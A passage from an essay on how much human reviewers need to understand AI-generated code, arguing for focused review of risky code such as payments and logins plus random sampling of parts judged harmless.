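### How much people need to understand

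These measures would take too much work to apply to every line, and several practitioners think nobody should try. They would reserve close human attention for code that handles payments, logins, data deletion and database changes, and accept a weaker understanding of prototypes that will soon be thrown away. Storey points out that no single person ever had to understand a whole system, as long as the team knew enough between them to change it safely.

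This view is sensible, and the amount of code AI produces leaves teams little choice. A team that can read 16,000 lines a week but merges 40,000 has to leave 60% unread, so it should at least choose which parts to skip.

Institutions misjudge which parts of their software are dangerous, as Comair did. The prompts that British caseworkers forgot to set must also have looked like routine office work. A team could guard against this by spending a tenth of its reading time carefully studying a random sample of the parts it has labelled harmless. If one in 50 of those parts is dangerous, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one dangerous part.
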